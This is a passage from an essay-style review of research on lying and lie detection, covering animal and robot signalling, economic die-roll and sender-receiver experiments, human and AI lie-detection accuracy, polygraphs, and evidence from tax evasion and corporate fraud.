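The robots never completely stopped giving away information about the food. As the light became less informative, other robots paid less attention to it, so hiding the food better brought little extra benefit. Mitri and colleagues found that selection for secrecy weakened as less information remained to hide. The population settled at a low level of information, with signalling behaviour that varied widely.

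### Selection and planning

Behaviour of this kind is weak evidence of planning. A simple rule, such as "change the call after a failed theft", could produce everything that Flower and colleagues observed in drongos. Flower told National Geographic (2014) that apparently complex behaviour may arise from simple mechanisms, and that animals can do something people do without having similar minds.

These studies also do not show how an agent that can plan would behave. Selection and trial-and-error learning favour lies that have worked before, which gives receivers repeated chances to adapt. A planner could predict that a familiar lie would fail and tell one its receivers had never encountered. It could also stay honest for as long as it expected to be checked. Lies become less effective as they become common, but this would not restrain a planner that told each lie only once.

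## Experiments on when people lie

People can work out in advance whether a particular lie will benefit them, which drongos, as far as anyone can tell, cannot do. The simplest economic model predicts that people will tell any lie that benefits them. Experimenters test this by giving people a chance to earn money by lying, with no penalty, usually among strangers who will not deal with each other again.

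### Ways of counting lies

Uri Gneezy (2005), in *Deception*, used a sender-receiver game. Two options, A and B, divide money differently between the players, and only the sender knows the amounts. She tells the receiver, truthfully or not, that one of the options will earn him more. He then chooses one and never learns what the other would have paid. Most receivers followed the advice, and senders expected them to, so a sender who wanted the option that was worse for the receiver had reason to lie.

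| Sender's gain from a successful lie | Receiver's loss | Senders who lied | People who took the selfish option when they could simply choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $1 | 36% | 66% |
| $1 | $10 | 17% | 42% |
| $10 | $10 | 52% | 90% |

People lied less when the lie did more harm, and more when it earned them more. But Sjaak Hurkens and Navin Kartik (2009), in *Would I Lie to You?*, pointed out that the share who wanted the selfish option (last column) changes in the same way. Dividing the share who lied by this share gives 55%, 40% and 58%, and these differences could be due to chance. The results therefore fit a population in which about half the people never lie and the rest lie whenever they prefer the outcome. On this reading, a large harm to the receiver reduces lying because fewer people want the outcome, not because the lie itself seems worse.

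Counting false messages also misses some deception. Matthias Sutter (2009) found that some senders in this game told the truth because they expected the receiver to do the opposite, like the double bluffers in Crawford's model of the Normandy landings.

In *Lies in Disguise*, Urs Fischbacher and Franziska Föllmi-Heusi (2013) had participants roll a die in private and report the result, so the experimenters, unlike in Gneezy's game, could not tell who lied. Participants earned the number they reported in Swiss francs, except that a six earned nothing. A fair die shows each number about 16.7% of the time, but 35% of participants reported a five, the most profitable number, and only 6.4% reported a six.

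Nobody gains by falsely reporting a six, so the people who reported one were presumably honest. They made up about 39% of the number expected to have rolled a six. By a similar calculation, about one participant in five lied to get the maximum payout. Fours made up 27% of reports, more than a fair die would produce, so some people lied but claimed less than the maximum.

In *Lying Aversion and the Size of the Lie* (2018), Gneezy, Agne Kajackaite and Joel Sobel compared a private draw with one that the experimenter could check. In the checkable version, participants clicked one of ten boxes on a screen to reveal a number, which the computer recorded. They could still report any number and collect the money. The most common lie was to claim the maximum, but partial lies were more common when the experimenter could not see the true number.

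### Why people give up the money

Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2019), in *Preferences for Truth-telling*, pooled data from 90 experiments in which more than 44,000 participants reported something only they knew. On average, participants gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. For example, if a die roll pays between $1 and $6, honest reports average $3.50, and if everyone lied to earn the most, all reports would be $6. The pooled result corresponds to an average report of about $4.10.

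Abeler and his co-authors then ran new experiments to distinguish between the possible explanations. Changing what participants believed about other people's reports made little difference, which counts against the idea that people lie because they think everyone else does. Two motives, a dislike of lying and a wish to look honest, fitted the results best.

A simple formula shows how these motives work together. Suppose someone who reports an amount r receives

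r − L − R·s(r),

where L is her lying cost, which she bears only if the report is false. R is how much she minds looking like a liar, and s(r) is the probability that an observer gives to her having lied. Say that she rolled the number that pays nothing, that L is 1 and R is 5, and that observers think half of all claims of 5 and a fifth of all claims of 4 are false. Claiming 5 is worth 5 − 1 − 2.5 = 1.5 to her, and claiming 4 is worth 4 − 1 − 1 = 2. The truth is worth 0, so she claims 4.

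If the experimenter can see the roll, s is 1 for any lie. Claiming 5 is then worth −1 and claiming 4 is worth −2, so she tells the truth. Someone with an R of 2 would claim 5 in both versions. A partial lie makes sense only as a way to hide that one is lying, which fits what Gneezy, Kajackaite and Sobel found. This suggests that partial lies are weak evidence that people dislike bigger lies more, as Kartik's model assumes. A wish to look honest cannot be the only motive, because in the private version it would give people no reason to connect their claims to what they rolled.

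### Larger sums and other populations

Most of these experiments pay a few dollars, and many participants are students. In the pooled data, payments ranged from a few cents to about $50, but the amount had little effect on the size of lies. In *Incentives and Cheating*, Kajackaite and Gneezy (2017) suspected that people rolling dice held back because they feared exposure. They asked other participants to think of a number, roll a die and say whether the two matched. Nobody could check what number a participant had thought of, and in this version people lied more as the payment rose.

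Students may also be less honest than other people. In *Representative Evidence on Lying Costs* (2014), Abeler, Anke Becker and Armin Falk telephoned a representative sample of Germans and asked them to toss a coin at home. Anyone who reported tails earned €15. Only 44% reported tails, less than the 50% expected by chance, so there was no sign of lying. Die-roll experiments with students usually find some lying.

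These results make it unlikely that small payments or student samples alone explain why people lie so little in experiments. But they don't show how often people would lie to save a business or avoid prison. Participants also make only one quick claim, whereas someone who falsifies accounts may have to keep lying for years. And people who lie easily may seek out jobs in which lying is profitable, an effect that laboratory experiments exclude by assigning roles at random.

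### Expecting to be believed

Participants in the die-roll experiments get the money whether or not anyone believes them, but outside the laboratory a lie usually has to persuade someone. In *Why Don't People Lie More?*, Gneezy and Serra-Garcia (2025) argue that people are honest partly because they overestimate how convincing the truth is.

They first described three conversations to 1,011 Americans and asked whether the listener would believe the speaker. In one, a car seller tells a buyer that no dog has travelled in the car. Of those surveyed, 46% thought the buyer would believe this if it was true, but only 27% thought so if it was false, although the seller's words were the same. The gap was similar when someone praised a friend's essay (87% and 68%) and larger when someone praised a friend's cooking (98% and 71%).

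In the second experiment, 100 students each recorded two 30-second videos, one describing a real news story and one describing a story they had made up. They could earn $10 if a viewer believed them. Another 193 people each watched 20 of the videos and guessed which were true.

| | Senders' prediction of how often viewers would believe it | How often viewers believed it |
|---|---|---|
| True video | 67% | 56% |
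| False video | 51% | 52% |

On average, senders correctly predicted how often viewers would believe their lies but overestimated how often viewers would believe their truths. Capraro and Halpern's model of translucent players would instead suggest that people overestimate how easily others can see through their lies. Individual predictions about false videos were uninformative, as senders who expected their false video to do well did no better than the rest. Predictions about true videos were somewhat informative, and viewers believed a true video 2.4 points more often for every ten points higher the sender's prediction was.

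In the third experiment, 276 new senders chose whether to record a true video or a false one. Some were paid the same either way, and others were paid $20 for a lie and $10 for the truth. Some received the money only if a viewer believed them, and others received it regardless. The figures below are the percentages of senders who chose to lie.

| | Same payment for truth and lie | Double payment for a lie |
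|---|---|---|
| Paid only if believed | 6% | 33% |
| Paid regardless | 10% | about 81% |

Gneezy and Serra-Garcia conclude that lying aversion is not the main reason for honesty here, because most people lied once they no longer had to persuade anyone. Their explanation probably accounts for some of the difference, but less than the comparison suggests. A sender with average beliefs who had to persuade someone would expect $6.70 from telling the truth (67% of $10) and $10.20 from lying (51% of $20), so lying still looked better by $3.50. That advantage would have been $4.80 with accurate beliefs, and it was $10 when payment was guaranteed. A sender willing to give up to $7 to avoid lying would therefore tell the truth when she had to persuade someone and lie when she didn't, even if she knew exactly how convincing she was.

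The need to persuade therefore removes $5.20 of the gain from lying, and the mistaken belief removes a further $1.30. Senders' beliefs varied widely, and a sender who thought viewers were at least twice as likely to believe the truth as a lie would do best to tell the truth. Gneezy and Serra-Garcia combine these beliefs with a moderate dislike of lying and some dislike of risk in their own calculations. They also note that inventing a news story on the spot is hard, which may have made the truth seem more convincing.

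The 81% figure is much higher than expected from the pooled results, possibly because the experimenters openly offered lying as an option and the viewers knew that many of the videos might be false. Some participants may have thought of the experiment as a game in which lying was allowed.

### Lies that the listener can and cannot expose

Reputation should deter a lie only if the other party can discover it. Tergiman and Villeval (2021), in *The Way People Lie in Markets*, tested this with a game in which the liar chooses how much to risk being caught. A project manager sees three cards, each with an even chance of showing a star. He tells an investor how many stars he has, and earns much more if she invests. Both players then see one of the three cards, drawn at random. She makes a profit if it has a star and loses most of her money if it is blank.

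If the manager claims three stars, a blank card proves that he lied, but if he claims two, neither result proves anything, because an honest manager with two stars also has one blank card. Players played 27 rounds, either with a new random partner each round or with the same partner throughout. The table shows how often managers told each lie when they could, excluding the few who never lied.

| Lie | Chance of exposure | New partner each round | Same partner |
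|---|---|---|---|
| Claims three stars, has none | 100% | 27.9% | 1.4% |
| Claims three stars, has one | 67% | 30.7% | 2.5% |
| Claims three stars, has two | 33% | 41.5% | 16.7% |
| Claims one or two stars, has fewer | 0% | 52.1% | 46.7% |

Managers with a fixed partner almost stopped telling lies that were likely to be exposed, but told deniable lies about as often as before. False announcements of all kinds fell from 50% to 31%. Of the managers with a fixed partner, 47% claimed three stars only when they had them and otherwise told only deniable lies, compared with 9% of managers whose partners changed. Among managers with a fixed partner, those who followed this strategy earned more, but they chose it themselves, so other differences between them and the rest may have contributed.

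The managers had good reason to fear exposure. Investors who were paired with the same manager throughout invested 16% of the time in the round after they caught him lying, compared with 63% after a blank card that did not prove a lie. They were reacting more to the lie than to the loss, and refusing to invest cost them money on average.

An investor who keeps the same manager could in principle detect deniable lies by counting how often the manager's claims are followed by a blank card. If a manager claims two stars whenever he has two or fewer, a blank follows 57% of the time, compared with 33% for an honest claim of two stars. Over 27 rounds that difference would often be noticeable. But Tergiman and Villeval found no clear sign that investors with a fixed partner reacted to how often the manager's two-star claims ended in a blank. Investors did become more reluctant to act on two-star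 claims as the game went on.

Among managers who lied at all, 85% of those with changing partners and 64% of those with a fixed partner lied at least once when no card had a star. The investor was then certain to lose, so a wish to help the investor can't explain these lies. It might explain other exaggerations, since investing is profitable on average even when only one card has a star.

### Misleading truths and silence

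Someone who wants to deceive and still be able to deny it can also avoid saying anything false. *Deceptive Communication* (Alempaki, Burdea and Read, 2021) gives the example of a manager who knows that the board has rejected an employee's promotion but doesn't want him to leave. She could say that the board is considering it favourably, which is a lie. She could say that promotions will be on the agenda at the next meeting, which is true but misleading because his won't be among them. She could also claim not to know, or change the subject.

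Their experiments had 3,615 participants in all. The state was either red or blue, and the sender always wanted the receiver to choose red. When the sender learned that the state was blue, she could either say so or send the one deceptive message available in her group, which was a direct lie, a partial truth, a claim of ignorance or silence. Since senders sometimes did not know the colour, a receiver could not be sure that an evasive sender was hiding anything. Sellers who conceal a certificate benefit from the same doubt when some sellers never received one.

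Senders deceived least often when the only way to do it was a direct lie, and the difference was statistically significant for partial truths and silence. If anything, senders expected a direct lie to be more effective than evasion, so doubts about its effectiveness don't explain the difference. Their expectation was right. Receivers were more likely to choose red after a direct lie than after any of the evasions, of which partial truths were the most persuasive.

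In another version, senders knew that the receiver would later find out what they had done, and the gap between direct lies and evasions shrank. Evasion therefore appealed to senders in large part because it protected their image. But they still deceived more often with partial truths than with direct lies, so many people seem to mind saying something false more than causing a false belief. Webber defends this distinction, which some definitions of lying blur. An experiment that counts only false statements will underestimate how much people deceive.

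Alempaki and colleagues gave each sender only one way to deceive, so they could measure how acceptable each method was but not whether senders would switch from lies to evasions. Kingsuwankul, Tergiman and Villeval (2026), in *Promise-Keeping and the Internal Judge*, came closer to observing a switch. Participants who took an honesty oath told the truth much more often, and those who broke it used ambiguity instead of blatant, detectable lies. This result needs replication, particularly because a well-known earlier study of honesty pledges contained fabricated data.

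### A few frequent liars

Researchers have to rely on self-reports to estimate how often people lie in ordinary life. In *Lying in Everyday Life* (1996), Bella DePaulo and colleagues had 77 students and 70 other people record every lie they told for a week. The students reported about two lies a day and the others about one.

These averages describe few people well. In *The Prevalence of Lying in America* (2010), Kim Serota, Timothy Levine and Franklin Boster asked 1,000 American adults how many lies they had told in the past 24 hours. The average was 1.65, but 60% said they had told none, and 5% told almost half of all the lies. That works out to about 16 lies each for the 5% and less than one each for everyone else.

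A single day's count can't distinguish habitual liars from people who happened to lie a lot that day. For *Unpacking Variation in Lie Prevalence* (2022), Serota, Levine and Tony Docan-Morgan therefore followed 632 people for 91 days, during which they reported 116,366 lies. About three-quarters of the participants consistently told few lies, and a few participants told most of them. Stable differences between people accounted for about 58% of the variation in lying, and day-to-day changes accounted for the rest. Nearly 90% of the lies were white lies, so these counts are weak evidence of how many people commit serious fraud.

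Surveys about lying can be inaccurate because frequent liars might lie to researchers too, and people forget small lies or disagree about what counts as a lie. Rony Halevy, Shaul Shalvi and Bruno Verschuere (2014), in *Being Honest About Dishonesty*, found some evidence that the answers reflect how people behave. People who admitted to frequent lying also claimed more in a private die-roll task. If lies are as concentrated as these surveys suggest, frequent liars can benefit from everyone else's honesty, like the dishonest 3% of suppliers in the inspection game.

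## Experiments on judging who is lying

Viewers in Gneezy and Serra-Garcia's experiment were barely more likely to believe a true video than a false one. Psychologists have run similar experiments for decades, with much the same result.

In *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, Bond and DePaulo (2006) combined 206 reports in which 24,483 people judged statements by 4,435 speakers. In a typical study, 41 judges each saw 16 strangers make one statement apiece, lasting about 52 seconds, and said whether it was true. The judges had no training, equipment or outside evidence. In most studies half the statements were lies, so guessing would have been right 50% of the time.

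The judges were right 54% of the time. They believed 61% of truths but recognised only 47% of lies. The difference reflects *truth bias*, the tendency to judge statements true more often than not. The best group scored 73% and the worst 31%, but nearly half of the variation between groups was due to chance.

These figures count against Gauthier's argument that honest people prosper by recognising each other. The argument requires two honest agents to be more likely to cooperate than a dishonest agent is to exploit an honest one. The detection probability is 0.47 and the false alarm rate is 0.39. If people judged their partners no better than this, two honest agents would cooperate with probability 0.61², or 0.37, and a dishonest agent would exploit an honest one with probability 0.53.

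### Professionals and gifted individuals

Bond and DePaulo's data included 2,842 people whose work is supposed to make them good at spotting lies, such as police officers. Hartwig and Bond (2011) report in *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?* that this group did no better than anyone else. Kassin, Meissner and Norwick (2005) presented prisoners' true and false confessions to students and police investigators. The investigators were more confident but generally less accurate, and they were prone to believe confessions. Telling them that half the confessions were false removed this bias but didn't make them more accurate.

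Maureen O'Sullivan and Paul Ekman argue that a minority of people are skilled at detecting lies, even though average scores don't show it. According to Science News' *Lie defectives*, they found some police officers who readily spot lies about crimes and some psychotherapists who quickly spot lies about feelings. But on a short test, some people will score high by luck. If 1,000 people guess whether each of 16 statements is true or a lie, about 38 will get at least 12 right. Bond and DePaulo reanalysed 142 studies with a method that corrects for this, and concluded that people barely differ in their ability to detect lies.

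### Why accuracy is so low

People might fail to tell who is lying because they look for the wrong signs, or because liars give off few signs. Surveys seem to support the first explanation. In 51 of 58 countries, the most common belief about liars was that they avoid eye contact, but liars look away hardly more than honest people do.

Hartwig and Bond found that people don't rely much on eye contact when they judge who is lying. They compared how strongly each of 57 signs correlates with lying and with being judged a liar. For example, liars give fewer details (a correlation of −0.20), and judges tend to suspect people who give fewer details (−0.37). In general, signs that correlated more strongly with lying also influenced judges more. But the signs were weak, with an average correlation of only about 0.09 with lying, compared with 0.25 with judges' verdicts.

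Hartwig and Bond then split judges' accuracy, measured as the correlation between lying and being judged a liar, into three factors:

0.21 = 0.36 × 0.63 × 0.93.

The 0.36 is how well the signs together predict lying, the 0.63 is how well they predict the judges' verdicts, and the 0.93 is how closely the two sets of predictions agree. If judges knew exactly which signs to use, the 0.93 would rise to 1, but accuracy would rise only to 0.23. If lying were as predictable as the things people judge in other fields, where the first factor averages 0.80, accuracy would be 0.47.

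Hartwig and Bond inferred the 0.93 figure from the other numbers, using an assumption about prediction errors that nobody has tested for lie detection. When they used values from other fields instead, the figure fell to between 0.73 and 0.86. Even then, the faintness of the signs would limit judges more than their choice of signs would.

In *Deception and Deception Detection*, the communication researcher Timothy Levine suggests that the small amount of accuracy has a different source. A few people are terrible liars who usually give themselves away, while most lie well. Suppose that judges always catch the terrible liars and suspect everyone else 39% of the time, whether or not they are lying. They would then catch 47% of lies overall if only about 13% of liars were this bad. Levine also finds that some people come across as honest and others don't, largely regardless of whether they are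 telling the truth.

### When trusting people is the right policy

According to Levine's *truth-default theory*, people normally assume that others are honest, and consider whether someone is lying only when something prompts them to, such as a contradiction. This assumption leaves them open to occasional deception, but Levine thinks it is usually the right policy because most communication is honest.

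The half-and-half mixture of truths and lies in most experiments hides how much this matters. Suppose that one statement in ten is a lie and that people judge as they did in Bond and DePaulo's data. Out of 1,000 statements, they would make these judgments:

| | Judged true | Judged a lie |
|---|---|---|
| 900 true statements | 549 | 351 |
| 100 lies | 53 | 47 |

Overall accuracy rises to about 60%, because there are more truths and people are better at recognising truths, but someone who believed every statement would be right 90% of the time. Only 47 of the 398 statements judged to be lies are actually lies, or about 12%, compared with 10% of all statements.

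Counting errors ignores how much harm each one does. If believing a lie is much worse than doubting a truth, some suspicion is justified. With no information about the speaker, doubt is the better choice when believing a lie is more than nine times as harmful as doubting a truth. After a judge decides that the speaker looks dishonest, that threshold falls to about seven and a half times. Judging the speaker's honesty therefore rarely changes what a sensible person should do, and when the stakes are high enough to justify doubting everybody, it would be better to check whether the statement is true.

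The average rate of lying can also be a poor estimate of the chance of a lie in a particular conversation, especially with someone like the false friend in Sobel's model, who lies only when the stakes are high.

Street (2015), in *ALIED*, argues that trust is an educated guess that people make when a statement itself gives little evidence of whether it is true. They base the guess on what they know about the situation, such as "most people tell the truth" or "salespeople often lie to me". As evidence about the statement gets stronger, they should rely less on these expectations. This would explain why police officers, who expect lies, are often inclined to disbelieve, and why people in some settings can judge something false as quickly as they judge it true.

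Street objects that truth-default theory has an open-ended list of triggers for suspicion, so anything that makes someone suspect a lie can count as a trigger. I think this objection is fair, but the two accounts agree more than they disagree. Levine (2021), in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, also expects people to do better when the content of a statement is informative. The accounts disagree mainly about whether people with no reason for suspicion judge how likely a lie is or don't think about lies at all.

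Neither account implies that being more suspicious would help. The recent paper *Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments?* cites large-scale replications in which trusting people believed more statements but were neither better nor worse at telling truths from lies. Stel and van Dijk (2021), in *Response*, report that making people distrustful lowered their accuracy, partly because they relied on false signs of lying. Levine doubts this explanation because most false signs are useless rather than misleading, so using them should do no worse than guessing.

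### Are serious lies easier to see?

Most of these experiments used lies that hardly mattered to the people telling them. Ekman has long argued that liars with a lot to lose feel strong emotions, such as fear or guilt, and find them hard to hide. A 2003 meta-analysis by DePaulo and colleagues gives this some support, because signs of lying were more pronounced when speakers were motivated to succeed and when they lied about wrongdoing.

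Samantha Mann, Aldert Vrij and Ray Bull (2004) found further support for this in a study of real suspects. They showed 99 British police officers clips from police interviews in which other evidence had established the truth. The officers were right about 65% of the time, well above 54%. But no civilians judged the same clips, so the difference could come from the suspects, the officers or the choice of cases.

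Honest people also get nervous when a lot depends on being believed, which is a problem for Ekman's argument. Bond and DePaulo found that speakers who were motivated to be believed looked more deceptive. If high stakes make liars and honest people look equally guilty, judges will catch more lies but also accuse more innocent people. It is much less clear whether high stakes widen the gap between the two groups. A later meta-analysis by Hartwig and Bond estimated that an ideal combination of signs could classify about 68% of statements correctly, and found no clear improvement when liars were more motivated.

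### Questioning that brings in evidence

Outside the laboratory, people seldom seem to catch liars just by watching them. Hee Sun Park, Levine and colleagues (2002) asked people to recall a lie they had discovered and how they had found out. Most described information from other people, physical evidence or a confession, often long after the lie. Levine says that very few had spotted the lie at the time from the speaker's behaviour alone. The survey doesn't cover lies that nobody discovered, and people may forget that an odd manner first made them curious.

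Background knowledge helps judges a good deal. Pete Blair, Levine and Allison Shaw (2010) gave some judges facts about the situation, such as where a crime occurred and what was stolen. These judges were right 75% of the time, compared with 57% for judges without the facts. Street reports that in a related experiment by Charles Bond and others, judges who knew the speaker's motive were almost always right. People who only see someone being questioned tend to believe the answers more, but they don't become more accurate.

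Interviewers can learn more from evidence by not revealing it too early. Suppose a suspect stole a wallet from a briefcase in a shop, and the police found his fingerprints on the briefcase. If they tell him this at once, he can say he moved the briefcase to look for something underneath it. If they first ask what he did in the shop, he may deny going near the briefcase, and the fingerprints then contradict him. An innocent suspect who had moved the briefcase would probably say so.

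Hartwig and colleagues tested this method in 2006 with 82 Swedish police trainees, who each interviewed one student playing a guilty or innocent suspect. Trainees who had learned to hold back the evidence judged correctly 85% of the time, against 56% for the others, although both groups had the same evidence. This is one of the largest gains in the field. The method depends on having evidence that the suspect doesn't know about. An innocent person who forgets a detail or hides something embarrassing could also look guilty.

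A different approach is to ask the speaker for checkable details, such as a card payment, a phone call or the name of a companion. Liars have reason to avoid these, just as Tergiman and Villeval's managers avoided claims that a card could disprove. The measured gain is modest. Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026), in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, convert earlier results to an accuracy of 59.7%. But this figure comes from only counting the checkable details, so it leaves out what an investigator would learn by checking them.

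Other interviewers try to make lying take more effort, for example by asking for the story in reverse order. Loconte and colleagues cite an accuracy of 71% for this approach, against 56% for standard interviews. They warn that researchers have often tested manual coding methods on the same statements they used to develop the scoring rule, which makes the results look better than they would on new statements.

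### The polygraph

The polygraph records a person's breathing, heart activity and sweating while an examiner asks questions. In the most common version of the test, the examiner compares reactions to a question about the crime with reactions to a vaguer question about past misconduct. In theory, a guilty person reacts more to the question about the crime and an innocent person more to the vaguer one. But an innocent person who is frightened by the accusation may not fit this pattern, and a guilty person can try to strengthen their reaction to the vaguer question, for instance by biting their tongue.

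The US National Research Council reviewed the evidence in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003). It concluded that polygraph tests about a specific incident, taken by people with no training in how to beat them, do much better than chance but fall well short of perfection. In the median laboratory study, a randomly chosen liar looked more deceptive than a randomly chosen truth-teller about 86% of the time. The Council thought most of the research was poor and that accuracy in real use was probably lower.

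It was more critical of using the polygraph to screen employees, because spies are so rare. In its example, 10 of 10,000 employees are spies, and the test is slightly more accurate than in the median study. If the examiners set the test to catch 8 of the 10 spies, 1,606 people fail, and about 199 in every 200 of them are innocent. If they make the test harder to fail, only 41 people fail, but 8 of the 10 spies pass.

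William Iacono and Gershon Ben-Shakhar reviewed the later research in 2019 and saw no reason to change the Council's conclusions. Charles Honts and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion in a 2021 meta-analysis of 138 data sets. Studies of real cases are hard to interpret because researchers often rely on confessions to learn who was guilty. Many suspects confess only because they failed the test and the examiner pressed them. A guilty suspect who passes usually doesn't confess, so the test's mistake is missing from the data.

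### AI systems as judges of people

In *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans*, Markowitz and Hancock (2024) collected nearly 1,000 judgments from people and language models about whether statements were true. People judged 59% to 64% of statements true, depending on the prompt, while the models judged 67% to 99% true. GPT-4 didn't raise the possibility of deception unless the prompt asked about it.

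A later set of experiments found a strong bias in the opposite direction, toward judging people to be lying. In *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments*, Markowitz and Levine (2025) ran 12 studies in which Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash judged recordings of people. In one study, the model correctly judged 85.8% of lies but only 19.5% of truths, according to a university news release, *Can AI tell when someone's lying?* (Higley, 2025). It caught most of the lies because it called most people liars. With equal numbers of truths and lies, its accuracy would be about 53%, much like an untrained person's. If one statement in ten were a lie, it would be right only 26% of the time.

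The model's bias also depended on the topic. It was most accurate, at 57.7%, when people described their feelings about friends, and it judged 71.7% of those statements true. In interviews that people judge with over 70% accuracy, the model's accuracy fell to 15.9% when the mix of truths and lies was realistic, according to the abstract in Neuroscience News' *AI Can Spot Lies, But Not as Well as Humans Can*. Google has since released several generations of newer models, so these figures are weak evidence of what current ones can do.

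Programs trained to classify written or transcribed statements do better. Loconte and colleagues combined results from 3,653 of them and estimated an average accuracy of 74.4%, where guessing would give 50%. Large language models, which researchers mostly used without special training, did slightly worse than much simpler statistical methods. The literature search ended in March 2025, so this analysis too leaves out newer models. Careful manual analysis of statements is about 70% accurate, and Loconte and colleagues suspect that judgments based on the words alone can't exceed 70–75% accuracy under current research methods.

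Even 74.4% may be too high. Many of the studies used a collection of hotel reviews in which the genuine ones came from a travel website and the fake ones from paid workers. A program could separate these by learning how the two groups write, without learning anything about lying. Accuracy dropped by about five percentage points when researchers tested programs on a different data set, and in some studies a program that worked on one kind of lie did no better than chance on another.

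People may not follow a program's advice. PsyPost's *Humans actively undermine AI lie detectors* describes a study by Loconte and others in which participants could overrule an AI system's verdicts. Their involvement never improved accuracy, and lowered it when the system was good, because they tended to reject confident accusations. The statements were text only, and participants had no money at stake. Their reluctance to accept accusations might serve them better in ordinary life. If one statement in ten is a lie and a program is right 74.4% of the time about both truths and lies, about three-quarters of the people it accuses are telling the truth.

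## Fraud and tax records before and after checking

Tax offices check tax returns by comparing them with reports from employers and banks or by sending an auditor, and rarely judge them from a person's manner. Their records show how much people lie when real money is at stake, both about income that others can check and about income that they can't.

### Income that somebody else also reports

Suppose a taxpayer hides $1,000 of income taxed at 30%. She saves $300, but if the tax office finds out, she owes the $300 plus a 75% penalty, $525 in all. Hiding the income saves her money on average unless the chance of detection is above 57% (300/525). Most people don't cheat, even though the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits well under 1% of individual returns each year and, by this calculation, nearly everyone would gain on average by cheating.

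An experiment in Denmark helps to explain why. Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, selected a representative sample of over 40,000 taxpayers. Auditors thoroughly checked a random half of them and left the rest alone. The audited taxpayers had failed to declare well under 1% of the income that employers, banks and other third parties reported, but roughly 40% of the income that no third party reported. Third parties reported about 95% of all income, so overall evasion was only around 2%.

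Danish employers and banks send their figures to the tax agency, which enters them on the return before the taxpayer sees it. Anyone who lowers the wage figure contradicts a record the agency already holds. The agency is therefore almost certain to detect underreported wages, even though it audits very few returns.

Having income that only the taxpayer reports, such as self-employment income, predicted evasion much better than age, sex or church membership did. This suggests that people with such income are not simply less honest than others. The next year, the researchers also sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen taxpayers. Both the letters and the earlier audits led people to declare more of the income that only they reported, but neither affected income reported by third parties, where people had little room to lie.

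Even so, the Danes declared more than half of the income that nobody else reported. Some probably feared an audit, and others may have disliked lying. The true share could be lower, because auditors can't find every cash payment.

This kind of check works only if the third party has no reason to join in the lie. An employer who deducts wages from taxable profits wants to report them in full. A homeowner who pays a builder in cash sends no report, and the two of them may save money by hiding the payment.

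The pattern is similar in the United States. Johnson's *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* reports that taxpayers report wages and salaries with 99% accuracy, but misreport about 55% of income for which the IRS gets little or no information from third parties. Employers also withhold tax from wages, so workers have less to gain from hiding them. The IRS finds that third-party reports improve compliance and that withholding improves it further.

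The 55% includes honest mistakes, so it does not measure lying. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has tried to estimate deliberate fraud separately. Its *Tax Fraud* (2026) puts the annual loss at $116 billion to $304 billion, or about 2% to 6% of tax owed. The estimate includes potential fraud that nobody has detected. The head of the IRS objected that GAO's definition of fraud was too broad and included other kinds of non-compliance, according to Reilly's *Tax fraud could cost US more than $300 billion annually, GAO finds*.

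Recent cuts at the IRS could show what happens when tax returns are checked less. CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds* reports that the agency collected $6.5 billion from audits in fiscal 2025, down from $10 billion a year earlier. Tax lawyers quoted in Hindustan Times' *America's New Tax Mantra* say more taxpayers now seem eager to cheat. The Danish results suggest that cheating would rise mainly on income that only the taxpayer reports, since a computer can still match wages to employers' records. Nobody has measured the effect yet. The latest estimates are projections for 2022, based on audits of returns from 2014 to 2016, and the next update is late.

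### The missing dependants

American taxpayers can reduce their tax by claiming dependants, who are mostly their children. On their 1986 returns, they only had to name each dependant, and they claimed 77 million. For 1987, the IRS also required a Social Security number for every child aged five or over, and the total fell to 70 million, according to the Los Angeles Times article *The IRS' Case of Missing Children*. Since the total fell on the first returns that required the numbers, people were reacting to the possibility of a check before the IRS had caught anyone with it.

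Some of the missing children were real, though Snopes notes that the best-seller *Freakonomics* popularised the idea that most or all of them had never existed. An IRS study described in the Los Angeles Times article *7 Million 'Dependents' Have Vanished After Rule Revised* found that government programmes were supporting more than 7% of the missing dependants, and that divorced parents had both claimed another 2%. Some parents of real children may also have failed to get a number in time. The drop is good evidence that false claims were widespread, but we cannot tell from it how many were for invented children.

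Before the change, filers could easily lie about having an extra child, with little risk. LaLumia and Sallee (2011), in *The Value of Honesty*, conclude that many filers had been cheating, but that far more had passed up substantial savings by not claiming extra dependants. They treat these forgone savings as evidence of how much people valued honesty, and find that this varied widely. Their result agrees with laboratory experiments in which many people turned down money they could have gained by lying.

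A Social Security number helps show that a child exists, but not that the child depends on the person filing the return. Later cheats used real children's numbers. Don't Mess With Taxes' *Craigslist ad seeking false tax dependent filing data leads to federal indictment* reports that a grand jury indicted a Missouri man over false returns linked to an online advertisement that offered parents $750 for each child they weren't claiming. HeraldNet's *ID thieves cash in on dead children's information* reports that 28 families said thieves tried to claim their dead children. Officials believed the thieves found the numbers in a public file of death records.

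Identity thieves also file whole returns in other people's names to collect refunds. A Treasury watchdog found that they stole much more than the IRS detected, according to a hearing record from the House Ways and Means Committee (2017). Requiring a number can therefore stop people from claiming made-up names but make stolen numbers more useful. These cases don't show how much of the earlier cheating changed form, but buying or stealing a number is harder than making up a name, so many of the parents who cheated in 1986 probably stopped.

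### Frauds that nobody finds

Tax offices can audit a random sample of people, but nobody checks companies for fraud this way, so records of corporate fraud omit the cases that were never detected. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2024), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, estimated the number of hidden cases by studying an event that exposed more frauds than usual.

The event was the collapse of Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms, after its audit client Enron, an energy company, turned out to be a fraud. Andersen's other clients had to find new auditors, who had no reason to protect Andersen's reputation. Regulators, investors and journalists also looked at these companies more closely. Dyck and colleagues counted frauds that began before 30 November 2001 and came to light afterwards, which the extra scrutiny could have exposed but not prevented.

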